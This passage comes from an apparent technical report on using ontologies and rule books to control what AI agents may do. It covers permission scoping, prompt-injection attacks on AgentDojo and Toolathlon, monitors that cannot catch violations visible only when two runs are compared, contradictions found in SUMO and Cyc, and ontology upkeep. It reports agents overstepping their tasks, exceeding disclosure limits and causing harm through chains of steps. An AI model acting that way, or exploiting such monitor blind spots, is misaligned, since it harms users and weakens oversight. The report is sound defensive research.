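A rule book that classifies tools but ignores their arguments would probably perform like the list of tools, refusing nothing necessary but leaving over a third of the weighted risk open. Permission Assistant did best among the real systems on both measures, but it uses a language model to judge each call, so its good average doesn't guarantee that any particular judgment is correct.

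### Pressure to widen permissions

Refusals can leave an agent with fewer completed tasks, as happened with SecureGARD. That tempts a team to permit a class called "other." Companies have accepted broad permissions before to save work. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task.

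Sending refused calls to a person helps only if that person reviews them carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested policies in which participants decided, for each category of action, whether an agent could always do it, could never do it or had to ask first. Under these policies, the agent carried out 148 actions that overstepped its task. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. In the example of the 100 uncovered calls, if a reviewer approves one of the two harmful ones, the company has to deal with the refusals and still suffers half of the damage.

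Part of the difficulty was that the categories were too coarse. Three of them contained both actions the agent needed and actions that overstepped the task, so "always" permitted too much and "never" blocked useful work. An ontology with narrower subclasses could separate some of these actions, but not those that differ only in whether the user's task calls for them.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

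A rule book can also cover every call correctly and still allow a harmful sequence, such as the file read followed by an email in FORGE's example. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the system permits a database query and an update to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but denies the query followed by the update.

In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents for such harm by giving 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects that contained hazards, such as a misleading file or a risky shortcut. Excluding runs in which the model was incapable of the task, several coordinated steps led to harm in 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and 37.6% of DeepSeek-R1's. Ordinary work contains fewer hazards, and newer models may do better. A rule about single actions might also have blocked a step in some of these runs.

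The remedy is often to keep a running total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed but the user had consented to only a limited amount overall. An agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced this to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

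Other combinations are harder because the harm depends on facts from different places. *SEAM* (2026) consists of tasks in which neither the instruction nor any single page is harmful, but carrying out the task would be. Each task involves a fact about a person, a fact about an object, and a link between them. Ordering lunch for a colleague would fit this pattern if one page mentions her nut allergy, another lists nuts among a dish's ingredients, and a third assigns her that dish. A reasoner is good at combining such facts, but someone would have to enter all three and think to write a rule about allergies.

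Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations can't be detected from a single run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers a colleague 10 o'clock. In another, identical except that the meeting is a confidential job interview, the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Both times are free in both runs, so each offer is fine by itself, but together they suggest that the offer depends on why the user is busy.

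The policy that this breaks compares any two runs t and t′:

If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the sensitive context. D selects the part of that context the agent may use, in this case which times are free. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α selects the parts of it that matter to the policy. The condition requires equal disclosures whenever the permitted information is equal.

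Any run has the same disclosures as itself, so no single run can break the condition. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run must therefore miss every violation. This is true whether the monitor uses an ontology, a list or a language model.

Nine language models judged the two runs step by step, and eight of them never objected in 30 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and the ninth detected it in 17 of 30 trials. Even then, the difference between the runs might be an innocent way of choosing between two free times.

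Comparing runs takes a lot of resources, and prevention is easier here. If the assistant receives only the free times, its offers can't depend on why the user is busy at other times. But the assistant then can't use those reasons to help the user, for example by leaving time to recover after the interview.

### Agents without a fixed job

An airline can list what its booking agent should do because the agent has a fixed set of tools and does one kind of work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 agent tools, contrasts narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, with general ones that control a browser or run any code. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent could do with general tools such as run_command.

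Even when the tools are specific, the right permissions may depend on the request. *Sapien* gives the example of a personal assistant with a send_money tool. The assistant needs the tool when the user asks it to refund someone, but using it would be theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy on send_money would either expose the user to theft or prevent refunds.

FORGE's results fit this contrast. In airline customer service, Palumbo and colleagues could translate a written policy into Datalog, and enforcing it raised average task success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. On AgentDojo's more varied tasks, one of their policies cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

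*Sapien* instead has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model is given only the request and the tools' documentation, so a hostile email cannot influence the initial policy. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list recent transactions first, and then to pay only a listed sender and only a listed amount. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list on a web page, the initial policy permits fetching the page, and the model writes the rest after it receives the list.

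The designers tested these policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks but also blocked one to five of the 97 harmless tasks. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and over 600 tools, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for a list of permitted tools. The designers had also disabled a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, because permitting it would have made most other restrictions pointless.

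Hong and colleagues object that having a model write the policy brings back the unreliability that the policy was supposed to remove. They are right that such a policy is not guaranteed to match what the user meant. A vague request can produce a policy that permits too much, and a small misunderstanding can block legitimate work. In one case, the policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Still, a fixed policy for a general-purpose assistant has to either permit send_money for every request or forbid it for every request, which may be worse.

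A company can also narrow the agent's tools. In the medical test, Hong and colleagues gave GPT-5 two general tools that could send any web request to the records system, and 39% of runs broke a rule. Replacing these with eight tools for specific operations lowered the share to 23% before any checks were added, but task completion also fell from 64% to 59%. With the checks added, the agent completed 67% of the tasks.

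## Contradictions and wrong inferences in large ontologies

A rule book can cover every call an agent makes and still return wrong verdicts, because some of its statements clash or are untrue. Three faults are easy to confuse:

| Fault | Example from the clinic | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Consent forms are both protected and public, nothing can be both, and form-8 is a consent form | A reasoner |
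| Conflict between rules | One rule permits agents to read consent forms and another prohibits it | A search for calls that match both rules |
| False axiom | Every invoice is a public document | A person who knows the clinic, or a test with a known answer |

Rules can conflict without creating a logical contradiction. AgenticRei, for instance, stores permissions and prohibitions as named rules and uses a priority to determine which one applies when they conflict.

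### How one contradiction proves everything

Suppose the clinic's ontology contains these four statements:

1. Every consent form is protected health information.
2. Every consent form is a public document.
3. Nothing is both protected health information and a public document.
4. Form-8 is a consent form.

Statements 1 and 4 imply that form-8 is protected. Statements 2, 3 and 4 imply that it isn't. Classical logic, on which OWL is based, then permits a proof about something unrelated, such as a $5 million payment:

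- Form-8 is protected, so this statement is true: "form-8 is protected, or the agent may make the payment". An "or" statement needs only one true part.
- But form-8 is not protected, so the first part is false.
- The second part must therefore be true, and the agent may make the payment.

Replacing "may make" with "must not make" gives an equally valid proof of the opposite. The definition of entailment leads to the same result, because an inconsistent ontology has no models in which a statement could be false.

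*Satisfiability Checking and Query Answering for Large Ontologies* (Weidenbach and Wischnewski, 2012) reported two contradictions in the version of SUMO that a theorem-proving competition had used. A program that found either one could have used it to "prove" every answer and win the competition's SUMO category.

Few policy engines would approve the $5 million payment. An OWL reasoner normally reports that the ontology is inconsistent and stops. If the policy engine treats this as an internal error and refuses every request, one misfiled consent form could halt every agent in the clinic. A plain Datalog engine avoids both the approval and the shutdown because its rules can add facts but cannot declare any false. It would list form-8 as both protected and public, and rules about other things would work as before.

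Most theorem provers prove a statement by adding its negation to the axioms and searching for a contradiction. As another safeguard, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) recommends checking that the proof uses the statement. If the prover reached its contradiction from form-8 alone, the result is irrelevant to the payment. A policy engine could likewise reject any permission whose derivation never mentions the call.

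### Contradictions in SUMO

SUMO's axioms are in a language more expressive than OWL, so checking them requires a general theorem prover. In *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover* (2006), Horrocks and Voronkov described adapting one called Vampire. It derives consequences from the axioms until it reaches a contradiction or runs out of time. Because no specific question guides this search, they changed Vampire's settings to suit large ontologies, which made it 12 times faster.

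Every tested version of SUMO contained contradictions. One involved ListFn, a function that makes a list from any number of items. It belonged to one class whose members take a fixed number of arguments and to another whose members don't.

They also tested an ontology of terrorism with about 18,000 axioms. Two knife attacks in it had the same name, but one was recorded with no deaths and the other with two. Another axiom equated an attack's death count with the number of victims who died, so Vampire derived 0 = 2. This took 1.7 seconds and generated more than 60,000 formulas. The mistake was in the facts, not the general axioms. Two suppliers that share an identifier, one approved and one not, could cause the same kind of contradiction in a company's rule book.

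As ontologies grow, searching all the axioms at once for a contradiction often fails. Schulz and colleagues therefore tested small subsets, because if a subset is contradictory, the whole ontology is too. Their program picks a term, collects axioms that use it, adds axioms that define the other terms in them, and gives a theorem prover three seconds to find a contradiction.

The researchers applied this method to a 2010 release of SUMO with 55,588 formulas, which people had believed to be consistent. Of 48,600 subsets, 653 were contradictory and 6,566 were consistent. The prover ran out of time on the other 41,381 (85%). Every contradiction involved the same wrong axiom, which defined the union of two sets using the relation "instance" instead of "member". After the researchers removed it, the method found no more contradictions.

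SUMO has since grown to about 80,000 hand-written statements. In *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, Pease and Schulz describe a search of 45,387 subsets that took over a day and found a contradiction with a 120-step proof. The proof involves the United Nations and a cyclone in the Southern Ocean, but neither caused the problem. To find the cause, a program removed axioms from the proof one at a time and checked whether the contradiction remained. The cause was an axiom that anything located in an air stream is a gas, which is false of a bird flying in one. Changing "located in" to "part of" fixed the axiom.

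Pease and Schulz typically find a few such contradictions each year, as provers improve. They point out that people used SUMO productively while these contradictions went unnoticed. This is plausible, because a typical answer uses only a few axioms and isn't affected by a contradiction elsewhere. This record of productive use is less reassuring for an agent under attack, since an attacker may look for the unusual combination of facts that ordinary users never reach.

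### How much these searches miss

Schulz and colleagues also planted errors in the Mizar library, a collection of computer-checked mathematics, by removing the condition that something is non-empty from more than 6,000 statements. They then alternated between searching for contradictions and correcting the altered statements that caused them.

The searches took about 400 hours of processor time and exposed 53 altered statements. Another contradiction turned up after three consecutive rounds had found none. Switching to Vampire exposed 29 more altered statements. The test files still contained 3,188. Some of these may be harmless, since a theorem can remain true without one of its conditions. Even so, a search that has stopped finding contradictions is weak evidence that none remain.

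The researchers found no contradiction in 286,614 subsets of the unaltered Mizar library, which has 146,700 formulas, more than twice as many as the SUMO release. This suggests that a large collection of axioms need not contradict itself. However, each theorem in Mizar needs a proof from earlier material, which a program checks. Most statements in an ontology have no such proof, because they describe the world. A company can't prove its policies either, because they are decisions.

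### False axioms that cause no contradiction

Theorem provers can also find some errors before those errors produce a contradiction. In *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies*, Álvez, Hermo and colleagues (2017) took axioms of the form "if A, then B" and tested, among other things, whether the ontology implies that A is never true. If it does, the axiom can never apply, and the ontology probably contains a mistake.

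They tested Adimen-SUMO, a version of SUMO's more general levels adapted for theorem provers. Earlier tests with questions drawn from WordNet, a dictionary database, had found no defects. The new tests found several:

- **Siblings.** One axiom made any two members of a brood siblings, but its author forgot to require two *different* members. Every duckling was therefore its own sibling. Another axiom rules that out, so the ontology implied that no brood has any members.
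- **Orchestras.** The author of another axiom meant that whatever a conductor conducts is an orchestra. Because of a wrong variable, the axiom classified the act of conducting as an orchestra. No activity can be one, so the ontology implied that nobody ever conducts an orchestra.
- **Atoms.** A third axiom gave every atom a proton and an electron as "components". The ontology reserves that relation for a class of objects that excludes atoms, so it implied that there are no atoms. The researchers replaced "component" with "part".

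Mistakes like these can stay hidden until somebody enters an actual duckling, concert or atom. In an agent's rule book, they can disable a prohibition. Suppose a clinic prohibits payments to unapproved suppliers, but its ontology defines a supplier as a company that the clinic has approved. Then no supplier can be unapproved, so the prohibition never applies. A reasoner can find this error by checking whether the class of calls a rule covers is empty in every model.

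Álvez and colleagues found a more extreme case in DOLCE, an ontology of very general categories. Vampire proved that one version, with 257 axioms, was consistent, but adding a particular thing of any sort produced a contradiction, so the axioms could describe only an empty world. The researchers had translated this version into the prover's language themselves. Another version, which states that particular things exist, is consistent, so the translation may have introduced the fault. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, had warned that proving a translated ontology consistent does not guarantee that the translation is faithful.

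### When a finger counts as an arm

Other false conclusions leave no class empty, so these tests don't detect them. The way SNOMED CT has represented anatomy provides an example. Doctors want an injury to a finger to count as an injury to the arm. To get this result from a very simple logic, the terminology's designers used three classes for each body part. For the arm, these are "entire arm", "arm part" and "arm structure", which includes the other two. The reasoner then works as follows:

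1. Every finger structure is a hand part, and every hand part is a hand structure.
2. Every hand structure is an arm part, and every arm part is an arm structure.
3. Every finger structure is therefore an arm structure.
4. An arm injury is an injury to some arm structure, so a finger injury is an arm injury.

Amputation has to work differently, because a patient who loses a finger has not lost an arm. The author should define "arm amputation" as the amputation of an entire arm. If the author chooses "arm structure" by mistake, the same four steps classify every finger amputation as an arm amputation.

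The ontology remains consistent, and every inference is valid. But because it classifies a finger amputation as an arm amputation, a hospital agent permitted to order artificial arms for patients with arm amputations could now order one for a patient who has lost a finger. Inheritance lets one prohibition protect every kind of health record, but it also passes a wrong definition on to every class below it.

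### Cyc's separate contexts

Cyc stores its axioms in contexts called microtheories, which also limit contradictions because each one only has to be internally consistent. One microtheory can contain the axiom that vampires exist, for questions about *Dracula*, while another contains the axiom that they don't. People writing axioms about one subject don't have to reconcile them with those about every other subject.

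This offers little protection against a contradiction in general knowledge that many contexts share. Weidenbach and Wischnewski tested about a million clauses from a translation of Cyc's base knowledge, leaving out the microtheories. They stopped after finding and fixing 35 contradictions. Schulz and colleagues found two more in a fragment of OpenCyc, one involving axioms that confused temporal things with geographical regions. Some of the 35 may not exist in Cyc itself, because a translation that makes its default axioms strict could turn ordinary exceptions into contradictions.

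Contexts also make some questions harder to answer. Suppose a clinic's research context allows agents to share study records with partner universities, because study records contain no names. Its treatment context makes all patient records confidential. A researcher asks an agent to send a partner university a scan that belongs to both a study and a patient's file. The research context permits this and the treatment context forbids it, so combining them brings back the contradiction that separating them avoided.

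Somebody has to write another axiom relating the two contexts, for example that a scan counts as a study record only after staff remove the patient's name. Ten contexts form 45 pairs, and any pair that shares a subject may need such axioms. The engine could instead use a single context, but then whoever or whatever selects it effectively decides the verdict. For agents, requiring permission from every applicable context seems safer, although this will cause more refusals.

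### How long a consistency check takes

The more a language can express, the harder it is to check. The worst cases differ greatly:

| Language | Checking consistency in the worst case |
|---|---|
| OWL 2 EL, a restricted form of OWL suited to large terminologies | Time grows as a fixed power of the ontology's size |
| Horn rules ("if A and B, then C") without functions | Time can grow exponentially |
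| OWL 2 DL, the form that reasoners such as HermiT handle | The check always ends in principle, but can take more than exponential time |
| First-order logic, into which researchers translate SUMO | A search can eventually find any contradiction, but may never confirm that there is none |
| OWL 2 Full | No program can decide every case |

Schneider and Sutcliffe (2011), in *Reasoning in the OWL 2 Full Ontology Language*, noted that nobody had yet built a reasoner for all of OWL 2 Full. If reasoning time grows exponentially with the number of axioms, it soon becomes prohibitive. For example, if checking ten axioms took a millisecond and each additional axiom doubled the time, checking 40 would take about 12 days.

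Real ontologies are rarely that hard to check, and their size can be a poor guide to how long checking takes. Weidenbach and Wischnewski's prover took 16 minutes to check the 9.9 million clauses of an extended version of YAGO, an ontology made up largely of simple facts, but 45 minutes to check an 82,000-clause extract from SUMO.

The computation needed to check an ontology is a weak objection to using ontologies for agents, because a company can choose a restricted ontology language and run the check before deployment. The agent then doesn't wait for the check at each call.

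### Checking an agent's rules before deployment

SecureGARD, whose ontology changes only between deployments, uses HermiT to check each proposed schema revision for consistency. This detects contradictions among the general axioms, but facts are added later, while the agent is working. The DOLCE case shows that a consistent schema can become inconsistent once facts are added. A sensible precaution is to add an invented instance of each class and run the check again.

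HermiT can't tell whether an axiom is true. Suppose the schema contained this one:

establishes(ReadEmailAction, VerifiedRecipient)

It would mean that reading an email is enough to verify a recipient. Nothing in the logic rules this out, so the schema would still be consistent. In the earlier example, where an email gives an attacker's address as Dora's, the engine would treat the address as verified once the agent read the email. The payroll file could then go to the attacker, unless SecureGARD's separate limits on where arguments come from blocked the call. Xiong and colleagues also test proposed axioms against recorded runs, which might catch such a mistake.

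A reasoner can also look for conflicts between rules in advance. For each pair of a permission and a prohibition, an engineer defines the class of calls that match both, and the reasoner determines whether that class can have members. With 50 permissions and 30 prohibitions, there are 1,500 pairs to check. Many of the reported conflicts will be false alarms, because under the open-world assumption two classes may overlap unless an axiom rules that out. For instance, the reasoner will allow for a file that is both an invoice and a genetic test result. An axiom that nothing is both removes this false alarm and lets the reasoner detect any file that someone has labelled as both.

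A priority can settle a genuine conflict in favor of the wrong rule. To catch this, someone has to compare the verdicts with what the company wants. Checking four payments this way exposed the missing permission in AgenticRei's sample policy, which depended on two yes-or-no facts. A policy that depends on 20 has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, cases. At 10 milliseconds each, an engine could work through them all in about three hours, but nobody could review a million verdicts by hand. The company can instead state a general requirement, such as "no high-value payment goes out without approval", and have a program check every verdict against it.

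## Keeping an ontology up to date

Tests before deployment show how a rule book behaves at the time of testing, but the ontology may need to change later. Upkeep includes the ontology's classes and the labels, links and rules built on them. For example, if a hospital buys a new kind of scanner and adds a class for its images, staff have to relabel the images already on file, and someone has to decide whether the existing rules about medical images should cover the new ones.

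### How much two long-lived ontologies change

Between November 2022 and July 2025, the editors of the Gene Ontology added 768 terms (their name for classes) and retired 4,173, almost a tenth of the ontology. Aleksander and colleagues report that this left 39,906 terms. By June 2026 the total had fallen to 38,263, according to Gene Ontology's notice to users, *Important* (2026).

Most of the retirements came from tidying up the ontology rather than from new discoveries. For many years, the editors added a term whenever somebody recording an experiment could not find a suitable one. More recently, they have reviewed the accumulated terms. For example, they retired "DNA methylation on cytosine" because the ontology listed the same chemical reaction twice, once as a biological process and once as a molecular function.

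Retiring a class can create far more work than the edit itself. The Gene Ontology's annotations link genes to its terms. When the editors retired "methylated histone binding" and some related terms, curators reviewed over 2,000 annotations by hand. The old terms recorded only that a protein attaches to a histone, one of the proteins that DNA winds around. The new ones distinguish between proteins that add a chemical mark to the histone, read it or remove it. A program could not have converted the annotations because the old terms didn't contain that information.

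SNOMED CT comes out in a new edition every month. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists these changes, among others:

- The editors added about 400 classes for sections of chromosomes.
- They revised the names of more than 100 classes that involve ethanol.
- They gave eight measurements, such as blood viscosity, new logical definitions.
- They retired 19 classes describing how diseases arise.
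- They retired 11 classes of the form "awaiting a procedure", because these describe administration rather than medicine.

The same edition includes a map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. For July, the editors added 84 classes to the map, updated 58 and retired 54. At that rate, they would make more than 2,300 changes a year.

Some changes to an ontology follow changes in outside sources. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* announces a planned revision of a family of tumor classes to match a new edition of the WHO's reference book on tumors. Other changes are purely technical. In July, SNOMED International raised the maximum length of a name from 255 characters to 4,096 and warned that this could disrupt software with a fixed limit. The Gene Ontology renamed its download files in June 2026 and planned to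 stop supporting the old addresses after September. A policy engine that fetched its classes from an old address would then stop receiving updates.

### Why these two have lasted

SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology each cover a limited subject, and their editors remove terms that fall outside it. SNOMED CT's editors had to remove the "awaiting a procedure" classes for this reason, and the Gene Ontology's editors have removed terms for chemicals that no known enzyme acts on. Cyc had no such limit, because almost any fact could count as common sense.

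They also have lasting support. SNOMED International's *2023 annual report* lists 48 members, nearly all of them countries, and 11 international editions that year. Membership fees pay for much of the organization's work. Public research grants have supported the Gene Ontology for over two decades. *The Gene Ontology Resource*, a report on the ontology's first 20 years, says that a small team develops its structure in consultation with outside biologists. A much larger group records what genes do, and the latest report has more than 130 authors.

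Both projects have many users, who supply corrections and give the projects a reason to continue. By 2020, more than 100,000 scientific publications had cited the Gene Ontology, according to the later report *The Gene Ontology resource*. SNOMED International accepts requests for new content, and in 2023 it worked with its Australian members to add terms for climate emergencies.

Two surviving ontologies are too few to prove that these conditions are sufficient, but they suggest what a company's rule book might lack. A rule book for an agent that only handles refunds covers a bounded subject, and the agent's owner has a reason to pay for upkeep. However, the rule book might have only one team of users, so fewer people will notice its mistakes.

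People will mostly report actions that were wrongly blocked, because few complain about a refund they should not have received. A team that updates the rules only in response to complaints will therefore keep making the rules more permissive. Regularly checking a random sample of permitted calls would counteract this.

### When a class moves, permissions move with it

The people who maintain SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology choose classes that describe medicine and biology well. Once a rule for an agent uses one of those classes, editing the class can also change what the agent may do.

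Joshi and colleagues present it as an advantage of AgenticRei that "extending the domain ontology *is* the policy update". If the clinic starts recording consultations and an editor adds "consultation recording" as a subclass of "health record", every rule about reading, emailing or deleting health records immediately covers the recordings.

The same mechanism can remove protection. Suppose the clinic's agents may email administrative documents to patients' employers, but not health records, and the ontology classes sick notes as health records. A records manager moves sick notes to "administrative document" because the office staff who issue them keep looking for them there. The agents may now email sick notes to employers, including any diagnosis written on them. Nobody has edited the policy, and a reasoner finds no contradiction.

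Whether such a change makes the agent more or less restricted depends on the kind of rule that names the class:

| Change to the class | A permission that names it | A prohibition that names it |
|---|---|---|
| A subclass moves in | Allows more | Blocks more |
| A subclass moves out | Allows less | Blocks less |
| Editors retire the class | No longer matches newly labelled items | No longer matches newly labelled items |

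Under default-deny, a prohibition that blocks less gives the agent new powers only where some permission covers the calls.

When an ontology retires a class, rules that refer to that class can miss new cases. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) records that the editors retired "end-stage renal disease" and its subclasses as outdated and replaced them with classes for stage 5 chronic kidney disease. The change involved 43 classes. Suppose a hospital's agent may reorder any regular medicine, except certain painkillers for patients with end-stage renal disease. After the update, doctors record new patients under stage 5, so the exception doesn't cover them and the agent may reorder the painkillers for them.

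Since the editors named replacements, a program could update the hospital's rule automatically. But some doctors use "end-stage" only for patients who need dialysis or a transplant, so stage 5 may include more people than they mean by the term. Someone with medical knowledge should decide whether the rule ought to cover them. The 11 "awaiting a procedure" classes have no replacements, so a hospital that used one in a rule would have to create its own class. Old replacements can also need correcting. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT May 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports that the editors reviewed 224 previously retired classes and updated the links to replacements where necessary.

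A company can see these effects before it installs an update. For each class that a rule names, a program can list all the subclasses that follow from the old version and from the new one, and report the differences. In the clinic, the report would show "sick note" moving from the prohibited class to the permitted one. The company can also run last month's tool calls through both versions and have a person review each verdict that differs. This second test finds changes that affect ordinary work, but it doesn't cover kinds of calls that didn't occur last month.

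Another precaution is to control who can edit the ontology as strictly as who can edit the policy. Joshi and colleagues want a procedure that lets a department extend its parent organization's rules without overriding them, and they describe this as an open problem. Letting departments add axioms but not delete them would partly solve it. A department couldn't then remove sick notes from the class "health record", but it could add an axiom that also classifies them as administrative documents. If the permission to send administrative documents has priority over the prohibition on sending health records, the agent may still send the sick notes.

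Delaying updates also causes problems. A hospital that keeps using last year's SNOMED CT avoids unexpected changes, but it will receive records from other hospitals with labels its rules don't cover. Agents may also end up using different versions. Chethan describes a platform at Siemens where nothing ensured that two cooperating agents used the same list of stations. Chethan's remedy is to give every agent in a session the same unchangeable, dated copy of the ontology, so that updates take effect only between sessions.

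### What a small ontology costs

Chethan reports that each of the six factory ontologies took 4 to 8 hours to write once the information was available, and that researching an unfamiliar industry took another 1 to 3 days. At the upper end of both ranges, one file of about 700 lines takes about four working days. At that rate, writing 100 files for a company would take one person 400 working days, or less than two years.

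That estimate would almost certainly be far too low. Each ontology consists of the same 45 named parts, such as stations, suppliers and failure codes, and the software won't load one that lacks any of them. Writing the later ontologies therefore mostly meant filling in a template, and the hours don't include designing it. The files also contain no rules about what an agent may do.

The factories were simulations, so the author knew everything in them from the start. Real companies often don't know what they have. Chethan gives the example of a temperature sensor on a soldering line, which process engineers call TT-4201 but which appears as %IW64 in the machine's control program and ReflowZone4 in the production software. Somebody has to discover that these are one sensor before the ontology can include that fact. In an old factory with undocumented settings and leftover variables, Chethan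 expects this to be a different and often harder project than writing the file.

People also have to agree on definitions, because more programming can't settle which one a company should use. Chethan notes that two business units may define "cycle time" differently. If one includes the time to load a machine and the other doesn't, a rule that halts any machine with a cycle time over ten minutes will treat identical machines differently.

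Some of the information to be discovered may already exist in digital form. Modern production equipment often runs servers that list machines and signals in a standard format. Chethan expects that connecting the ontology to these servers would take weeks rather than months, but nobody had done this for the Siemens system.

The figures cover writing the ontologies but not maintaining them. As a rough comparison, additions and retirements in the Gene Ontology together came to about 11% of its terms in less than three years, or roughly 4% a year. At this rate, a company ontology with 500 classes would gain or lose about 20 classes a year, which one person could manage alongside other work. But a company that buys a competitor or replaces its accounting software may have to revise a large part of its ontology within weeks, while its agents continue to work.

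### How SecureGARD revises its ontology

Xiong and colleagues let a language model, GPT-4o, propose changes to the ontology that controls an agent, but not decide which changes to accept. The proposals are based on evidence from recorded runs on the AgentDojo benchmark. The researchers used 40% of the benchmark's tasks to generate proposals, 10% to check them, and the remaining 50% to test the finished system.

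A program first discards failures that the ontology didn't cause, such as a bad plan or a broken tool. It summarizes each remaining run as a record e = ⟨a, S⁻, S⁺, y, g⟩:

- a is the class of action.
- S⁻ and S⁺ are the verified states before and after it.
- y is the result.
- g identifies the user task, so that several runs of one task count as a single piece of evidence.

The model receives short summaries of these records. It may propose only axioms that use the existing classes and the four existing relations between actions and states. For example, it might propose that sending an email requires a verified recipient. To support this axiom, it needs cases from separate tasks in which the email had to wait because the recipient was unverified, and others in which the same action was ready once the recipient was verified.

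This contrast guards against OntoGuard's mistake of treating an expert's habit as a requirement. The instructions to GPT-4o state that the order of events alone does not prove that they are related.

A proposed revision removes some axioms, Δ⁻, from the current schema T and adds others, Δ⁺:

T′ = (T \ Δ⁻) ∪ Δ⁺

The new schema T′ has to pass four tests:

1. The training evidence supports the revision, and the revision corrects the failure that prompted it.
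2. HermiT, the reasoner, finds no contradiction.
3. Every conclusion on a protected list still follows from the schema.
4. The revision agrees with the evidence set aside for checking. This evidence can veto a proposal but can't be used to support one.

If several revisions pass, the system picks the one that adds and removes the fewest axioms. After the last round, the researchers freeze the schema.

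This procedure produced the 24 axioms that stopped the remaining attacks on the ASB benchmark. With them, GPT-4o-mini completed slightly fewer of the benchmark's tasks without an attack (34.8%, down from 36.5%) and slightly more under attack (32.5%, up from 31.8%).

Xiong and colleagues stress that a revision can't widen the agent's authority, because they keep the limits on what it may do separate from the axioms that the model can revise. This is true in a narrow sense, but if a revision deleted the axiom that emails require a verified recipient, the agent could send an email within those limits that it previously had to hold. The third test would prevent this only if the requirement were on the protected list. The experiment's list had just six checks, and a company would need many more, which people would have to choose.

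The experiment also provides little evidence about upkeep over several years. The researchers built one improved schema from one benchmark and then stopped. Because the model can't create classes, a person would have to add one for any new kind of action. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explored how the system behaves when tools change quickly.

The procedure also cannot detect a change of policy. Suppose a clinic decides that agents may no longer send test results by email. Runs recorded before the decision include emails that were sent successfully, with no sign that the next one should be blocked, so someone at the clinic has to change the rule.

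### What language models can take over

Language models can draft axioms much faster than people. Early in the project, Cyc's staff needed about 80 minutes per rule. At that rate, a rule book of 500 axioms would take 667 hours to write. If a model drafts the axioms and an expert spends five minutes checking each one, the work takes about 42 hours. Almost all of that time is review, and the expert has to check every axiom because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

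A test involving Gene Ontology editors suggests that this review takes expertise. In the test, language models wrote definitions for new terms. Aleksander and colleagues report that some of the definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and that only the more expert curators noticed.

The project has since deployed an AI agent that researches and creates terms. The project's editors are still evaluating the agent, which uses ROBOT, a program that checks changes to an ontology. A subtly wrong definition can still pass such checks.

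Sterling summarizes several other comparisons. In some, language models were worse than people at building ontologies, but in another they produced better ontologies than novice engineers. On a benchmark called OntoURL, models were better than people at reasoning with an existing ontology. In a further study, models could not build an ontology from well-structured gibberish. Sterling concludes that a model's success depends on how thoroughly people have already documented the subject.

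Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than those in these studies. But better reasoning can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down, such as the three names of the sensor on the soldering line. A model is likely to be more useful for medicine, which has textbooks and coding manuals, than for the unwritten habits of one accounts department. It could still help the department by interviewing staff and comparing their answers.

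Sterling therefore has a human expert write the ontology, starting from the general categories of Basic Formal Ontology. A language model then turns it into code and determines what roles the agents should have, and the expert corrects the ontology after seeing the results. Sterling has used this method in seven domains but rightly calls that a small sample.

Joshi and colleagues note that turning a written policy into formal rules currently takes people who understand both governance and logic. They suggest that a language model could do the translation and a program could then verify the output, but they leave this to future work. The model-written policies in *Sapien* left some attacks possible and blocked a few harmless tasks. A permanent rule book might do better because people could review it before use, but any mistake they missed would affect every request.

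Formal verification can't show that the rules match a vague sentence. If the clinic's policy is that agents "should not share records without good reason", a model could translate this as "only with the patient's consent", "only with a doctor's approval" or "only for treatment". Each version is precise enough for a program to enforce. A model can list the alternatives and find cases where they give different results, but the clinic has to choose between them.

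## Disagreement over borderline cases

After a clinic defines what counts as a good reason to share a record, its staff must apply that definition to particular requests. Two staff members may know the facts and the wording of the rule and still classify the same request differently. The policy engine's output then depends on whose classification is entered.

### A vehicle in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in 1958. A rule bans vehicles from a public park. It clearly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and a margin where its meaning does not settle whether it applies. In the margin, an official cannot deduce the answer from the rule and has to choose. Hart later called this feature of language open texture, borrowing the term from the philosopher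 Friedrich Waismann.

More information about the roller skates, such as their weight, speed or price, would not help an official decide whether they are a vehicle.

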